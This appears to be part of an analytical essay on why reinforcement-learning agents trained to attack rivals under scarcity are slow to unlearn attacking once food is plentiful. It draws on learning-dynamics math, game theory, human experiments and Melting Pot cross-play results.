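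Integrating this from a starting chance q₀ up to 1/2 gives the number of updates until A forages as often as it attacks:

T = [1/q₀ − 1/(1 − q₀) + 2 ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)] / (hD)

This is about 13, 108 and 1,013 divided by hD for q₀ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. To apply it to the apple patch, treat each 30-step cycle as one decision and set h to 0.01:

| Chance of foraging at the start | Costly tags (L = 1.2, D = 2.5) | Neutral tags plus a 0.1 penalty (D = 0.1) | Neutral tags (D = 0) |
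|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 530 updates | 13,000 | No push to stop |
| 0.01 | 4,300 | 108,000 | No push to stop |
| 0.001 | 40,500 | 1,013,000 | No push to stop |

If D = 0, nothing pushes the attack rate down, although noise in the updates may move it either way.

The attack rate also falls unevenly. Starting from q₀ = 0.001, about 89% of the time passes before A forages in even 1% of its meetings with B. An experimenter who stopped during that stretch would see an attack rate above 99% and might conclude that A was not learning.

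In practice, A learns from the actions it happens to take, and when q is small, nearly all of the average push towards foraging comes from the rare meetings in which it forages. Until A forages, the move to plenty can even strengthen attacking. A's critic still predicts about 5 apples per cycle, but a tag on the rich patch is followed by 12.5, so tagging is reinforced. Foraging would bring 15 and be reinforced more strongly, which makes up for this on average, but an agent that goes a long time without foraging will become more likely to attack.

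### A learner that switches after seven attacks

Q-learning can drop an attack much faster. Suppose an agent faces only one situation, has stored values of 1.0 for attacking and 0.5 for foraging, uses a step size of 0.1, and always picks the action with the higher value. If attacking now earns 0, each attack lowers the stored value of attacking by 10%. That value is 0.53 after six attacks and 0.48 after seven, so the agent then switches to foraging.

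Once the stored value has settled at 1.0, extra training on attacks doesn't delay the switch, but a smaller drop in reward does. If attacking still earned 0.4, the switch would take 18 attacks. If it earned exactly 0.5, the value would fall toward 0.5 without reaching it, so the agent would never switch.

Q-learning does less well on the apple patch, because abundant apples raise the return from both actions. A arrives with stored values of 5 for tagging and 3 for eating beside B. Each tag on the rich patch brings 12.5 apples, so the stored value of tagging rises. The value of eating beside B stays at 3 because A never tries it, so without exploration A would keep tagging forever.

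If A instead picks at random in one meeting out of ten, it forages in one out of twenty. It needs to forage 15 times before the value of foraging passes 12.5, which takes about 300 meetings. This is still shorter than most of the policy-gradient times, but it depends on how often A explores. A deep Q-network like those in Gathering may take longer because it also trains on stored experience, which would include profitable attacks from the old map until new experience replaced them.

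### More training in attacking, more time to unlearn it

The two-action equation also describes how A learned to attack, if we replace D with the advantage of attacking. The time A needs to return to even odds therefore equals the time it spent moving away from them, multiplied by the old gain from attacking and divided by the new loss. A tag gained 2.0 apples on the poor patch and loses 2.5 on the rich one, so an agent that started at even odds and trained for 100,000 updates on the poor patch would need 80,000 updates on the rich one to return to even odds.

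*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves a more general version for two actions. If an agent makes n updates while one action earns 1 and the other 0, and the payoffs then swap, it needs at least n more updates to undo the learning. If the step size shrinks with the square root of time, it needs at least 3n − 4√n + 1. For example, undoing 10,000 updates would then take at least 29,601 more.

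They also point out that learning slows when an agent visits the relevant situation less often. Attacking makes such visits rarer, because each tag removes B for 25 steps.

Chains of decisions could make this worse. An attack in Gathering may require turning, lining up a shot and hitting twice, and an early step looks bad only once the agent handles the later ones well. Laroche and Tachet des Combes construct a chain in which each added decision at least doubles the number of policy-gradient updates needed, though they acknowledge that it exaggerates the problem. In a more ordinary test, an agent could take a smaller reward immediately or walk to the end of a line for a larger one. Policy-gradient methods again took much longer than the alternatives to find the better choice.

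One of those alternatives always moves the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead. With a step size of 0.1, it would need at most 78 updates to undo 10,000. But it reacts just as strongly when the lead comes from noise in the estimates, so it needs reliable estimates.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, propose removing one of the two slowing factors instead. Their method is based on replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory, which for two actions is

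dq/dt = h D q (1 − q)

The time to reach even odds is now ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)/hD, which is 2.2/hD, 4.6/hD and 6.9/hD for the three starting points in the table. From q₀ = 0.001, this is almost 150 times faster.

Hennes and colleagues show the problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A policy-gradient learner fell further behind the best fixed choice the longer the game lasted. When they added a third action that always lost the round, the learner fell behind much faster. Hedge, a method that adds up each action's past payoffs, stayed within a constant distance of the best fixed choice.

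But *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) finds that replicator dynamics and Hedge also slow down greatly when payoffs change. The tests used rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed every 3,000 rounds, and the paper attributes the delay to accumulated values that still reflected the old game.

The two results are compatible because a replicator learner leaves a given q₀ quickly but also reaches extreme values sooner while attacking is rewarded. In the two-action model, 100,000 updates on the poor patch would again take 80,000 updates to reverse. The replicator learner's advantage is largest if something keeps q from becoming extremely small.

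### How useless actions protect an attack

With more than two actions, the chance of foraging can fall before it rises. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) used exact, noise-free gradients to train a learner to choose between actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When it started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for those actions, it was close to the best policy within 100 updates. When it started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. In an example with five actions, the learner stayed near an inferior one for about 8 million updates.

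This happens because policy gradients reinforce any action that does better than the agent's current average. If A nearly always tags but sometimes stands still, the idle cycles pull its average below what a tag earns. Training then reinforces tagging at almost full speed, but reinforces foraging slowly because A rarely tries it.

Mei and colleagues derive a condition for three actions that can be applied to the apple patch. On the rich patch, A earns 15 apples per cycle by foraging, 12.5 by tagging and 0 by standing still. When A nearly always tags, foraging becomes more likely relative to tagging only if A is at least 12.5 / (2 × 2.5) = 2.5 times as likely to forage as to stand still. If A forages and stands still equally rarely, its chance of foraging falls at first and starts to recover only after standing still has become rarer.

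In the worst cases, unlearning is far slower. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that the number of updates needed to converge can grow very rapidly with how far ahead the agent looks, even with exact gradients and a favorable starting policy. This result shows what can happen in some environments and doesn't estimate how long unlearning takes in a typical game.

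*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) addresses this trap by giving less weight to actions that turn out worse than average, especially rare ones. In the extreme version, the learner ignores these actions, so standing still can no longer make tagging look good. Mei and Osband prove that the time the learner spends near the inferior action grows at most with the logarithm of how many times likelier that action is than the best one.

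However, the same limit is also divided by the total chance of choosing anything other than the inferior action. If A has only two actions, that total is q, and there is no useless third action to ignore. The extreme version then works out to be slightly slower than an ordinary policy gradient. The method should therefore help an attacker that sometimes wastes time, but not one that only attacks or forages.

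Mei and Osband also tested a neural network, in an experiment that resembles overtraining on attacks. They first trained it to give the same wrong digit for every handwritten number, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradients, longer wrong training led to higher final error, even though the network used Adam, an optimizer that enlarges small gradients and might have been expected to remove much of the delay. With the new method, the final error was about the same however long the wrong training had lasted. The wrong training used labels rather than rewards, so the experiment shows how recovery depends on a bad starting point, but not how rewards create one.

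An agent that ignores bad outcomes can keep taking a harmful action. Mei and Osband describe two situations governed by one shared parameter, so the agent must take an action with the same probability in both. The action earns 10 in one and loses 100 in the other. An ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid it, but the extreme version of the new method settles on taking it one time in eleven. An attacker that can't tell poor maps from rich ones might keep attacking for the same reason.

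### What an entropy bonus changes

Many policy-gradient methods add a bonus for keeping the policy varied. Its size depends on the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a constant τ. In the two-action model, the bonus changes the push on z from hDq(1 − q) to

h q (1 − q) (D − τz)

An agent that almost always attacks has a negative z, so the bonus adds to the push towards foraging. With τ = 0.2 and q = 0.001, it adds the same push as 1.4 more apples of advantage. This speeds up learning by about half if tags lose the agent 2.5 apples, and makes it about fifteen times faster at first if they lose it only 0.1. In Mei and colleagues' five-action example, a bonus of the same strength also made escape much faster.

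The bonus changes how often A makes neutral attacks, but it doesn't eliminate them. At D = 0, it moves A towards attacking half the time. With a penalty of 0.1 and τ = 0.2, A would settle at attacking in 38% of its meetings with B. If A lost 2.5 apples per tag, it would attack in about four in a million. An experimenter who sees neutral attacks decline should therefore check whether the bonus caused the decline before concluding that A has learned they are useless.

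The bonus may help most before the transfer. With τ = 0.5, A's chance of foraging on the poor patch would stay at or above 1.8% however long it trained. Starting from 1.8%, A would need at most about 63/(hD) updates to reach a 50% chance of foraging on the rich patch, even without the bonus. Long training would therefore no longer lead to slow unlearning, though A would forgo a few attacks while attacking was still the better choice.

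Mei and colleagues caution that an entropy bonus is a poor exploration strategy, because it varies the agent's actions without regard to what the agent doesn't know. With the bonus, A would try standing still as readily as sharing the patch.

### Whether long training wears out the network

A network can also become less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. An attacker with this problem would unlearn attacking slowly even if it still foraged fairly often. Recent studies suggest that the problem is real but may not be the main obstacle to unlearning.

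In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more reliable on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so it doesn't simply build up as training continues. In the hardest settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss.

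*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) likewise attributes poor performance in continually changing environments mainly to instability, not to networks that learn too little. Instability could make A unlearn attacking faster, if new training erases the habit, or more slowly, if new training damages the foraging skills that A needs as an alternative.

The speed of the change matters too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when the environment changes gradually, and notes that earlier research mostly used abrupt changes. A transfer from scarcity to plenty is usually abrupt. Researchers could raise the yield slowly, but in the apple patch that would first make attacking more profitable, because a tag gains the most at L = 0.5. A slow change might preserve the network's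 ability to learn while giving A more practice in attacking.

None of these studies involved attacks. If A unlearns attacking slowly, the cause could be that its network has lost plasticity or that it rarely forages. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train a new network to copy A's choice probabilities, then continue training both networks on the rich patch. If the copy unlearned attacking just as slowly, lost plasticity would not be the reason.

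### An agent that destroyed its own food supply

In Tree Gridworld, a game without fighting, an agent took a long time to correct a damaging behavior even though it never stopped learning. Shah and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for each tree it chopped down. The map holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree appearing on a given step is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one left, and one in a million with none left.

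At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped trees. As it improved, its reward rose, and everything it had experienced favored chopping faster. It then cleared most of its maps and received almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and later to hold back until at least seven were standing. The same pattern appeared in other training runs. With the chance of regrowth on a bare map set to zero, the agent never recovered.

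The delay probably has a different cause from the delays in the two-action model. An agent on a bare map has no trees, so it can't learn that sparing them would help. It was training on 256 copies of the map at once, but if all of them were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere among them only about once every 3,900 steps.

An agent that kills every rival could have the same problem, because it would have nobody left to share the map with. It would learn faster if rivals returned quickly, or if episodes restarted often with rivals nearby. But in Tree Gridworld, overharvesting failed because of the agent's own success at harvesting, not because the rules changed after a period when overharvesting was profitable in the long run.

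### Kills that faded in a survival game

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) describes a game in which kills nearly vanished during training. Agents move around a room, pick up items that restore health, and can hit one another at close range. A safe zone shrinks until it disappears, and agents outside it gradually lose health. Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps under several sets of rules.

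In the version where kills nearly vanished, two agents each earned 1 point per step alive and nothing for a kill. The episode ended when only one was left, so an agent that killed the other stopped earning points. By the end of training, the agents still swung their weapons often when nobody was near, but had almost stopped swinging them when an opponent was within range. In a version with added boxes, kills stayed close to zero throughout, and the agents attacked only boxes.

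These agents started from scratch under rules where killing reduced their future reward, without first learning that attacking was rewarded. Their early kills probably came from more or less random actions. The result shows that agents can learn to hold back under such rules, but not how long an agent with a well-established habit of attacking would take to do so.

In another version, the episode continued until both agents were dead, which removed this disadvantage. Kills rose early in training and then leveled off at less than one per episode. The agents didn't seek each other out, but they almost always attacked when an opponent was in range. This would fit the prediction that training doesn't reduce attacks that neither help nor hurt the attacker, but these attacks may have been slightly useful, since a dead rival can't hit back or take healing items.

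Fanti also tried the first set of rules with two teams of two. Kills were most common between 2 and 4 million steps and then slowly declined, but at the end of training the agents still almost always attacked opponents within range. They had spread out across the map, so they probably met less often. Dividing the number of attacks by the time opponents spent within range would have shown whether the agents also became less likely to attack when they met.

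Researchers could use the game to test unlearning properly by adding one more stage of training. They would first train agents under rules where killing a rival helps an agent live longer, for example because healing items are scarce and the episode continues after a kill. They would then make the items plentiful, end the episode at the first death, and keep training the same agents. For comparison, agents trained only under the second set of rules would show how long it takes to learn restraint without an earlier habit of attacking.

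## When other agents' attacks keep attacking worthwhile

The unlearning calculations assumed that B neither learns nor fires back. But when researchers move a whole population from a poor map to a rich one, all the agents on the rich map have experience of the poor one. Each may then have a sound reason to keep attacking because the others still do, even without any habit, misread cue or outdated value.

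### Striking first on the rich patch

At L = 1.2, A loses 2.5 apples when it tags B, because it misses 5 steps of eating. If B tags A, A misses 25 steps and loses 12.5 apples. Suppose B attacks with probability p, and A can always prevent this by tagging B first. A then loses 2.5 apples if it attacks and 12.5p on average if it doesn't, so attacking is better whenever p is above 20%.

B faces the same choice. If each attacks in 60% of their meetings, an agent loses 7.5 apples on average by holding fire and only 2.5 by attacking, so both have reason to keep attacking. If each attacks in 5% of meetings, an agent loses about 0.6 by holding fire, so both do better to stop attacking. A mostly hostile population and a mostly peaceful one can therefore both be stable under the same payoffs. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behavior alone.

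In practice, A may lose the race to tag first. If A wins it with probability f when both attack, the threshold rises to 20% divided by f. The threshold is 40% when the chances are even, and attacking first is never worthwhile if A wins fewer than one race in five.

Making the patch even richer would not help, because each agent can eat only 0.5 apples per step, so both losses stay the same at any yield above 1. Shorter removals would help. If a tag removed its victim for 10 steps instead of 25, the threshold would be 50%, and at 5 steps or fewer, striking first would never be worthwhile.

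Pooling the apples also removes the reason to strike first. A tag at L = 1.2 lowers the shared total by 15 whoever fires it, so A gains nothing by firing first. In the patch, other agents' attacks can therefore keep attacking worthwhile after a move to abundance, but not after a move to shared rewards.

### Greed and fear

The patch also shows how abundance affects greed and fear, the two motives Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. Both terms describe payoffs, so an agent can have either motive without feeling anything.

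The table shows how many apples A eats in 30 steps on each patch, assuming each agent is equally likely to win the race when both attack.

| | Poor patch (L = 0.2) | Rich patch (L = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold fire | 3 | 15 |
| Only A attacks | 5 | 12.5 |
| Only B attacks | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both attack | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Greed: A's gain from attacking a peaceful B | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Fear: A's gain from attacking a hostile B | +1.5 | +3.75 |

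Abundant food removes greed, the incentive to attack a peaceful agent, but more than doubles fear, the incentive to attack an agent that attacks. Fear grows because an agent that is out of play now misses far more food. This changes the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma in the poor patch to a Stag Hunt in the rich one, where both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst.

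Gathering agents trained with plentiful food from the start, however, did not learn to attack. Their early shots were random, and random shots seldom land the two hits needed to tag a moving rival, so the danger of being tagged was probably always too small to make attacking first worthwhile. Agents that have already learned to aim are more dangerous to those around them.

Experiments show that people sometimes attack out of fear even when they have nothing to gain. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports one in which 176 students in Japan each received 1,000 yen and played one round in pairs. Either player could press a button that cost the presser 100 yen and the partner 500, the same one-to-five ratio as in the rich patch. Only the first press counted, and nobody could earn anything by pressing. Still, 19.3% of the students pressed. At that rate, a student who held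 back lost 96.5 yen on average, so pressing was slightly worse even for someone certain to be first.

In an earlier experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, an attack made the partner lose 1,000 yen, and almost half of the participants attacked when both players could. When only one player in each pair could attack, one participant in 26 did. Nearly all the attacks therefore depended on the partner's ability to attack. None of the participants had trained in attacking beforehand.

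### How a group's history selects the outcome

If two outcomes are stable, a group's past may determine which one it reaches, an effect economists call hysteresis. *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) tested this with 32 groups of four students, who each chose high or low effort in each of 60 rounds. High effort cost more and paid off only if all four chose it, much as holding fire is worthwhile only if rivals hold fire too.

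Romero changed the cost of effort gradually. Groups achieved high effort 85% of the time when the cost had risen to 0.5 from a low level, but only 13% of the time when it had fallen to 0.5 from a high level, although the game was the same at that point. After a period of very low cost, the groups that had started at a high cost achieved high effort 69% of the time when the cost returned to 0.5.

Expectations may not explain all of this, as some students may have carried on as before. When the cost had risen to 0.99, 66% still chose high effort, which made sense only for someone more than 99% sure that the other three would too.

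Veterans on a rich map resemble the groups whose cost had fallen. On the poor patch, attacking was better whatever the rival did. Peace becomes possible once the yield rises, but none of the agents has experienced it. Romero's temporary change suggests that one remedy is to shorten removals to 5 steps or fewer until the agents learn not to attack, then restore the 25 steps. The peace should last as long as agents attack in fewer than 20% of meetings.

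Other experiments found less carryover. Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated Stag Hunt with anonymous, randomly matched partners. Inefficient play in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not carry over to the Stag Hunt. That switch is the closest human parallel to a move from the poor patch to the rich one. Efficient play in the Stag Hunt did not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma either. But Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, found that people who had coordinated well in earlier games were more likely to cooperate in a later Prisoner's Dilemma.

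One possible reason for the difference is that Romero kept groups together and changed one number slowly, whereas switching to a new game gives people reason to think everyone will reconsider. A trained network would draw that conclusion only if its training had taught it to.

### Exploration can start the fighting again

For an agent learning alone, more exploration speeds up unlearning. When several agents learn together, it can destroy a peace that they have already reached. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a smooth form of Q-learning in which agents usually pick the better action but sometimes pick the worse one. In the two-action case, the agents settle where

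odds of attacking = e^(G/δ)

Here G is the gain from attacking, given how often the other agent attacks, and δ sets the amount of exploration.

In their Stag Hunt, two agents begin by cooperating. As exploration rises, each becomes a less reliable partner, until cooperation is no longer worthwhile and both switch to the safe action. They keep choosing it after exploration returns to zero. A large enough increase in just one agent's exploration has the same effect.

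The agents end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is where both choose the action that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. On the rich patch that action is attacking, since 50% is above the 20% threshold. With G = 12.5p − 2.5, the peaceful outcome disappears once the exploration level δ passes about 0.64 apples. At that point each agent attacks in only about 5% of meetings, but every random attack gives the other a little more reason to attack. An experimenter who increases exploration after transfer to help agents unlearn attacking could therefore make it persist. If removals lasted fewer than 10 steps, not attacking would be risk-dominant, and the same increase in exploration would lead veterans to stop fighting.

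*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of repeated Stag Hunts, reaches a similar conclusion for policy-gradient learners. It argues that agents whose cooperation falls below the threshold do not recover, because each further update lowers it again. It also shows that the obvious remedy, making agents averse to risk, makes the problem worse. Holding fire is the risky choice, since it brings either 15 apples or 2.5. An agent on the rich patch that subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation from its average return would start attacking when its chance of being attacked reached 12%, instead of 20%.

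Deep Q-learners show the same tendency. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when these learners shared a single policy, cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, with results for each setting averaged over 30 runs.

### Why mutual attack is hard to leave

Suppose A and B both attack by default but choose at random between attacking and holding fire in one meeting out of ten, so B holds fire in one meeting out of twenty. When A holds fire, it eats 2.5 apples if B attacks and 15 if B doesn't, or about 3.1 on average. When A attacks, it gets 12.5 if it always attacks first. A's low estimate of the value of holding fire is therefore correct, and further learning won't change it. The two can stop attacking by default only if they happen to hold fire together often enough for both to notice.

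Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, measured how often this happens in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent earned 2 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected. A lone defector earned 2.5 and its partner lost 0.5. The agents started by defecting and played 10,000 rounds. The table gives the share of runs in which they escaped mutual defection at least once.

| Step size α | Explores in 5% of rounds | In 10% | In 20% |
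|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% |

Slow Q-learners stayed in mutual defection, while fast ones that explored a lot nearly always left it. But the settings that helped them leave also made cooperation fragile. With a step size of 0.5 and 10% exploration, the agents averaged 1.16 per round, which means they cooperated only about 16% of the time. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise describes regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor.

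Veterans on a rich patch should find it easier to keep the peace than Compte's agents did, because those agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, which also tempts players to exploit a cooperative partner. Even in that game, a small bias toward cooperation helped. An agent that favored cooperation by about 4% when comparing its two values averaged 1.45 against a partner without the bias.

### A population that recovered

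Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that cooperation can return without any built-in leniency. They simulated 2,500 agents that all played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Each agent could adjust its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated (reciprocity) and its chance of cooperating after its partner defected (forgiveness). After each round of games, every agent changed both probabilities in the direction that most increased its own payoff.

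When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in constant defection. When their rates varied widely, it settled on a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed at first in both cases, but where rates varied, some slow learners were still likely to return cooperation, which made it worthwhile for others to cooperate with them.

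Wolfe and Plotkin then disturbed populations that had reached cooperation. The populations recovered in all 500 simulations with varied rates and in none of the 500 with a single rate.

This result is less encouraging for agents trained on a scarce map, because they start out fighting, whereas the disturbed populations had been cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that once forgiveness is at its minimum and reciprocity is low enough across the population, agents end up always defecting, whatever their learning rates. In populations that had learned at a single rate, introducing varied rates after forgiveness had collapsed did not restore cooperation. Recovery seems to depend on some agents still responding to cooperation with cooperation. The agents in Gathering could hardly do this, because they have no memory of earlier meetings.

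### One veteran among peaceful agents

To separate this cause from habit, researchers could place a single veteran on the rich patch with agents that never attack, and let it keep learning. Each attack would lose it 2.5 apples and protect it from nothing. For comparison, they could place a second veteran among other veterans. If attacks fade among the peaceful agents but continue among the veterans however long training lasts, the rivals are keeping them going. If the first veteran also keeps attacking, its rivals can't be the reason, and slow unlearning is the more likely explanation.

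Every rival the veteran met in training attacked it, so it may fire on sight at an agent that would have left it alone, and the first few meetings would therefore prove little. With frozen weights and no memory, it would keep doing so unless peaceful rivals looked or moved differently from hostile ones in a way it had learned to recognize.

In the reverse test, an agent that trained amid plenty and never learned to attack would join a group of veterans and continue learning. If it starts attacking, the group makes attacking worthwhile, because the agent had no habit of attacking when it joined.

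In the first test, the researchers should freeze the peaceful agents' weights. In a group of five, each peaceful agent has four possible opponents, including the veteran. If the agents meet equally often and can't tell one another apart, a veteran that always attacks gives each peaceful agent a 25% chance of being attacked in any encounter, which would be enough to teach the peaceful agents to strike first if they were still learning.

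## What tests with unfamiliar co-players show

A veteran placed among peaceful agents on the rich patch is also facing unfamiliar rivals. Unfamiliarity alone can change how an agent behaves, so an experimenter needs to know how large that effect is. Researchers measure it with cross-play, in which they pair agents that trained separately and let them play without further learning.

### How agents fit themselves to one another

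An agent learns only from the situations its co-players create. Suppose agent B always returns to the apple patch from the left. Agent A learns to wait with its beam pointing left and never practices searching for a rival. A version of B from another training run might return from the right and eat undisturbed, even though A's policy hasn't changed.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect, which they call joint-policy correlation. They ran the same two-player experiment several times and changed only the random seed. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then built a matrix with a row for every player-1 policy and a column for every player-2 policy. Each entry is the pair's combined return, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal entries come from partners that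 trained together, and all the others come from strangers. If D is the average of the diagonal entries and O the average of the others, the loss from playing with a stranger is

loss = (D − O) / D

The main test was Laser Tag, in which two agents with a limited view move around a small map. An agent that hits the other twice with its beam earns 1 point and sends the victim back to a starting position. Episodes last 1,000 steps.

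| Game | Trained together (D) | Trained separately (O) | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Apple gathering, no tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |

(The averages printed for the middle map actually give 60.7%.) The loss grew with the size of the map, as agents saw less of it at a time. Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with deep Q-networks, the method used to train the original Gathering agents.

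### What the losses imply about attacking

Laser Tag rewards every tag directly, so it can't show whether agents that learn to attack as a means to another reward keep attacking once it no longer helps. A tag earns the shooter 1 point and takes none from the victim, so the pair's combined return is the number of successful tags. On the smallest map, partners that had trained together made about 30 tags per episode, compared with about 20 for agents trained separately. On the largest map, the numbers were about 20 and 6.

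Tags were worth as much against strangers, so the drop can't mean that attacking had stopped being rewarding. More likely, the agents had learned to find and hit one particular opponent. They may have fired as often as before and missed more. So if researchers moved A to a food-rich map with new rivals and its successful tags fell by two thirds, they couldn't conclude that the food had made A less aggressive.

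The apple game shares its name with the Gathering of earlier sections, but its agents can't tag each other, so its tiny loss isn't evidence about aggression. It does show that foraging skills can work just as well beside a stranger, presumably because the two agents don't need to coordinate, as Lanctot and colleagues suggest.

A transfer experiment could separate the effect of new rivals from the effect of more food. Researchers would train many pairs at L = 0.2, then test each A with every B on the poor patch and the rich patch. They would make a matrix for each patch, recording A's attack rate instead of the pair's return. Pairs that trained together would be on the diagonal, so comparing the two diagonals would measure the effect of abundance with a familiar rival. Comparing the diagonal with the other entries on the poor patch would measure the effect of an unfamiliar rival while food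 is still scarce.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained each player against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. This cut the losses on the three Laser Tag maps to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. Because the game rewards tags, smaller losses mean the agents became better at tagging strangers. Training with varied rivals could likewise make an attack learned under scarcity work against more opponents, without teaching the agent when to stop.

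### The Melting Pot protocol

The strangers in Lanctot and colleagues' matrix were all trained the same way, whereas Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, introduces strangers with deliberately different behavior. Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate with a background population (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). The substrate is the physical world, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that take some of the places in the game. The agents under test, called the focal population, take the rest. They can train on the substrate without limit, but they never meet the background agents before the test and don't learn during it.

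Focal agents outnumber background agents in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone, so harming the background population lowers it only if the harm also reduces the focal agents' returns.

The first version also included a test in which every player is a copy of the same policy. This test could be revealing for a policy that gains by shooting first at peaceful players, because its opponents would shoot first too.

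The three versions of Territory are the games most relevant to attacking. Players claim walls by painting them, and after 25 steps the paint dries and each wall starts to earn its owner about 0.01 points per step. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode and leave all of that player's walls free to claim. Attacking is therefore a means to reward, as in Gathering, but its effect is permanent.

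In some Territory scenarios, the background players are the aggressive agents from *Melting Pot 2.0*, which trained alongside agents that got a bonus for zapping. They got no such bonus themselves, because the designers wanted them to fight hard while still pursuing the game's real reward. Co-players' rewards can therefore make an agent aggressive even if its own reward includes nothing for attacking. In the tests, the agents still attack often against new opponents. But attacking can still free up walls there, so the tests don't show that it persists after it stops being useful.

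### Scores against aggressors and passive players

The 2021 paper gives average focal returns for several learning methods. It also gives them for versions of each method that shared rewards during training, for an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario, and for an agent that acted at random.

| Territory test | Self-interested agents | Shared-reward agents | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
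| Open map, scenario 0 | 40.5 to 53.1 | 7.3 to 21.1 | 45.1 | 4.7 |
| Separate rooms, scenario 0 | 128.0 to 186.4 | 70.6 to 161.5 | 203.8 | 9.1 |
| Separate rooms, scenario 1 | 5.7 to 27.3 | 4.3 to 15.3 | 273.4 | 1.8 |

In the second version of Melting Pot, scenario 0 places eight focal agents with one aggressor, and scenario 1 places one focal agent with eight aggressors. If the first version used the same order, ordinary agents did reasonably well against a single aggressor but very badly when surrounded by them. The exploiter scored 273.4, so a much higher score was possible. The return alone doesn't show whether the exploiter defended its room well, shot first, or moved into space that others had left.

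On the open map, agents that had shared rewards in training did far worse than self-interested ones. This may be because they had never learned to defend themselves, but *Melting Pot 2.0* points out that shared rewards also make it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, and can produce lazy agents that leave the work to others. None of these tests pools the rewards of agents that had already learned to attack for their own benefit.

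The second version adds scenarios with background players that do nothing. It presents the Territory results as learning curves instead of a table of scores. Surprisingly, in the Territory variant with separate rooms, where one focal agent joins eight players that do nothing, some trained agents earned less than a random agent, though most earned more. The weak agents evidently failed to take advantage of an almost empty map, but their low scores don't show whether they wasted time on attacks.

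Normalized scores are even harder to interpret. *Melting Pot 2.0* rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. On that scale, the best ordinary agent in the third row of the table would score about 0.09. But in one scenario where a lone agent visits a group of aggressors, even the exploiter did no better than random play, so a poor result there can receive a high normalized score.

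### What a focal score leaves out

Melting Pot changes only the co-players, so its scenarios can show how an agent copes with new rivals, but not what it does when resources become plentiful or rewards become shared.

A low score can also result from opposite mistakes, either chasing neighbors instead of painting walls or never firing and losing walls to an aggressor. A high score doesn't prove restraint, because an agent can earn more by removing peaceful neighbors and taking their territory.

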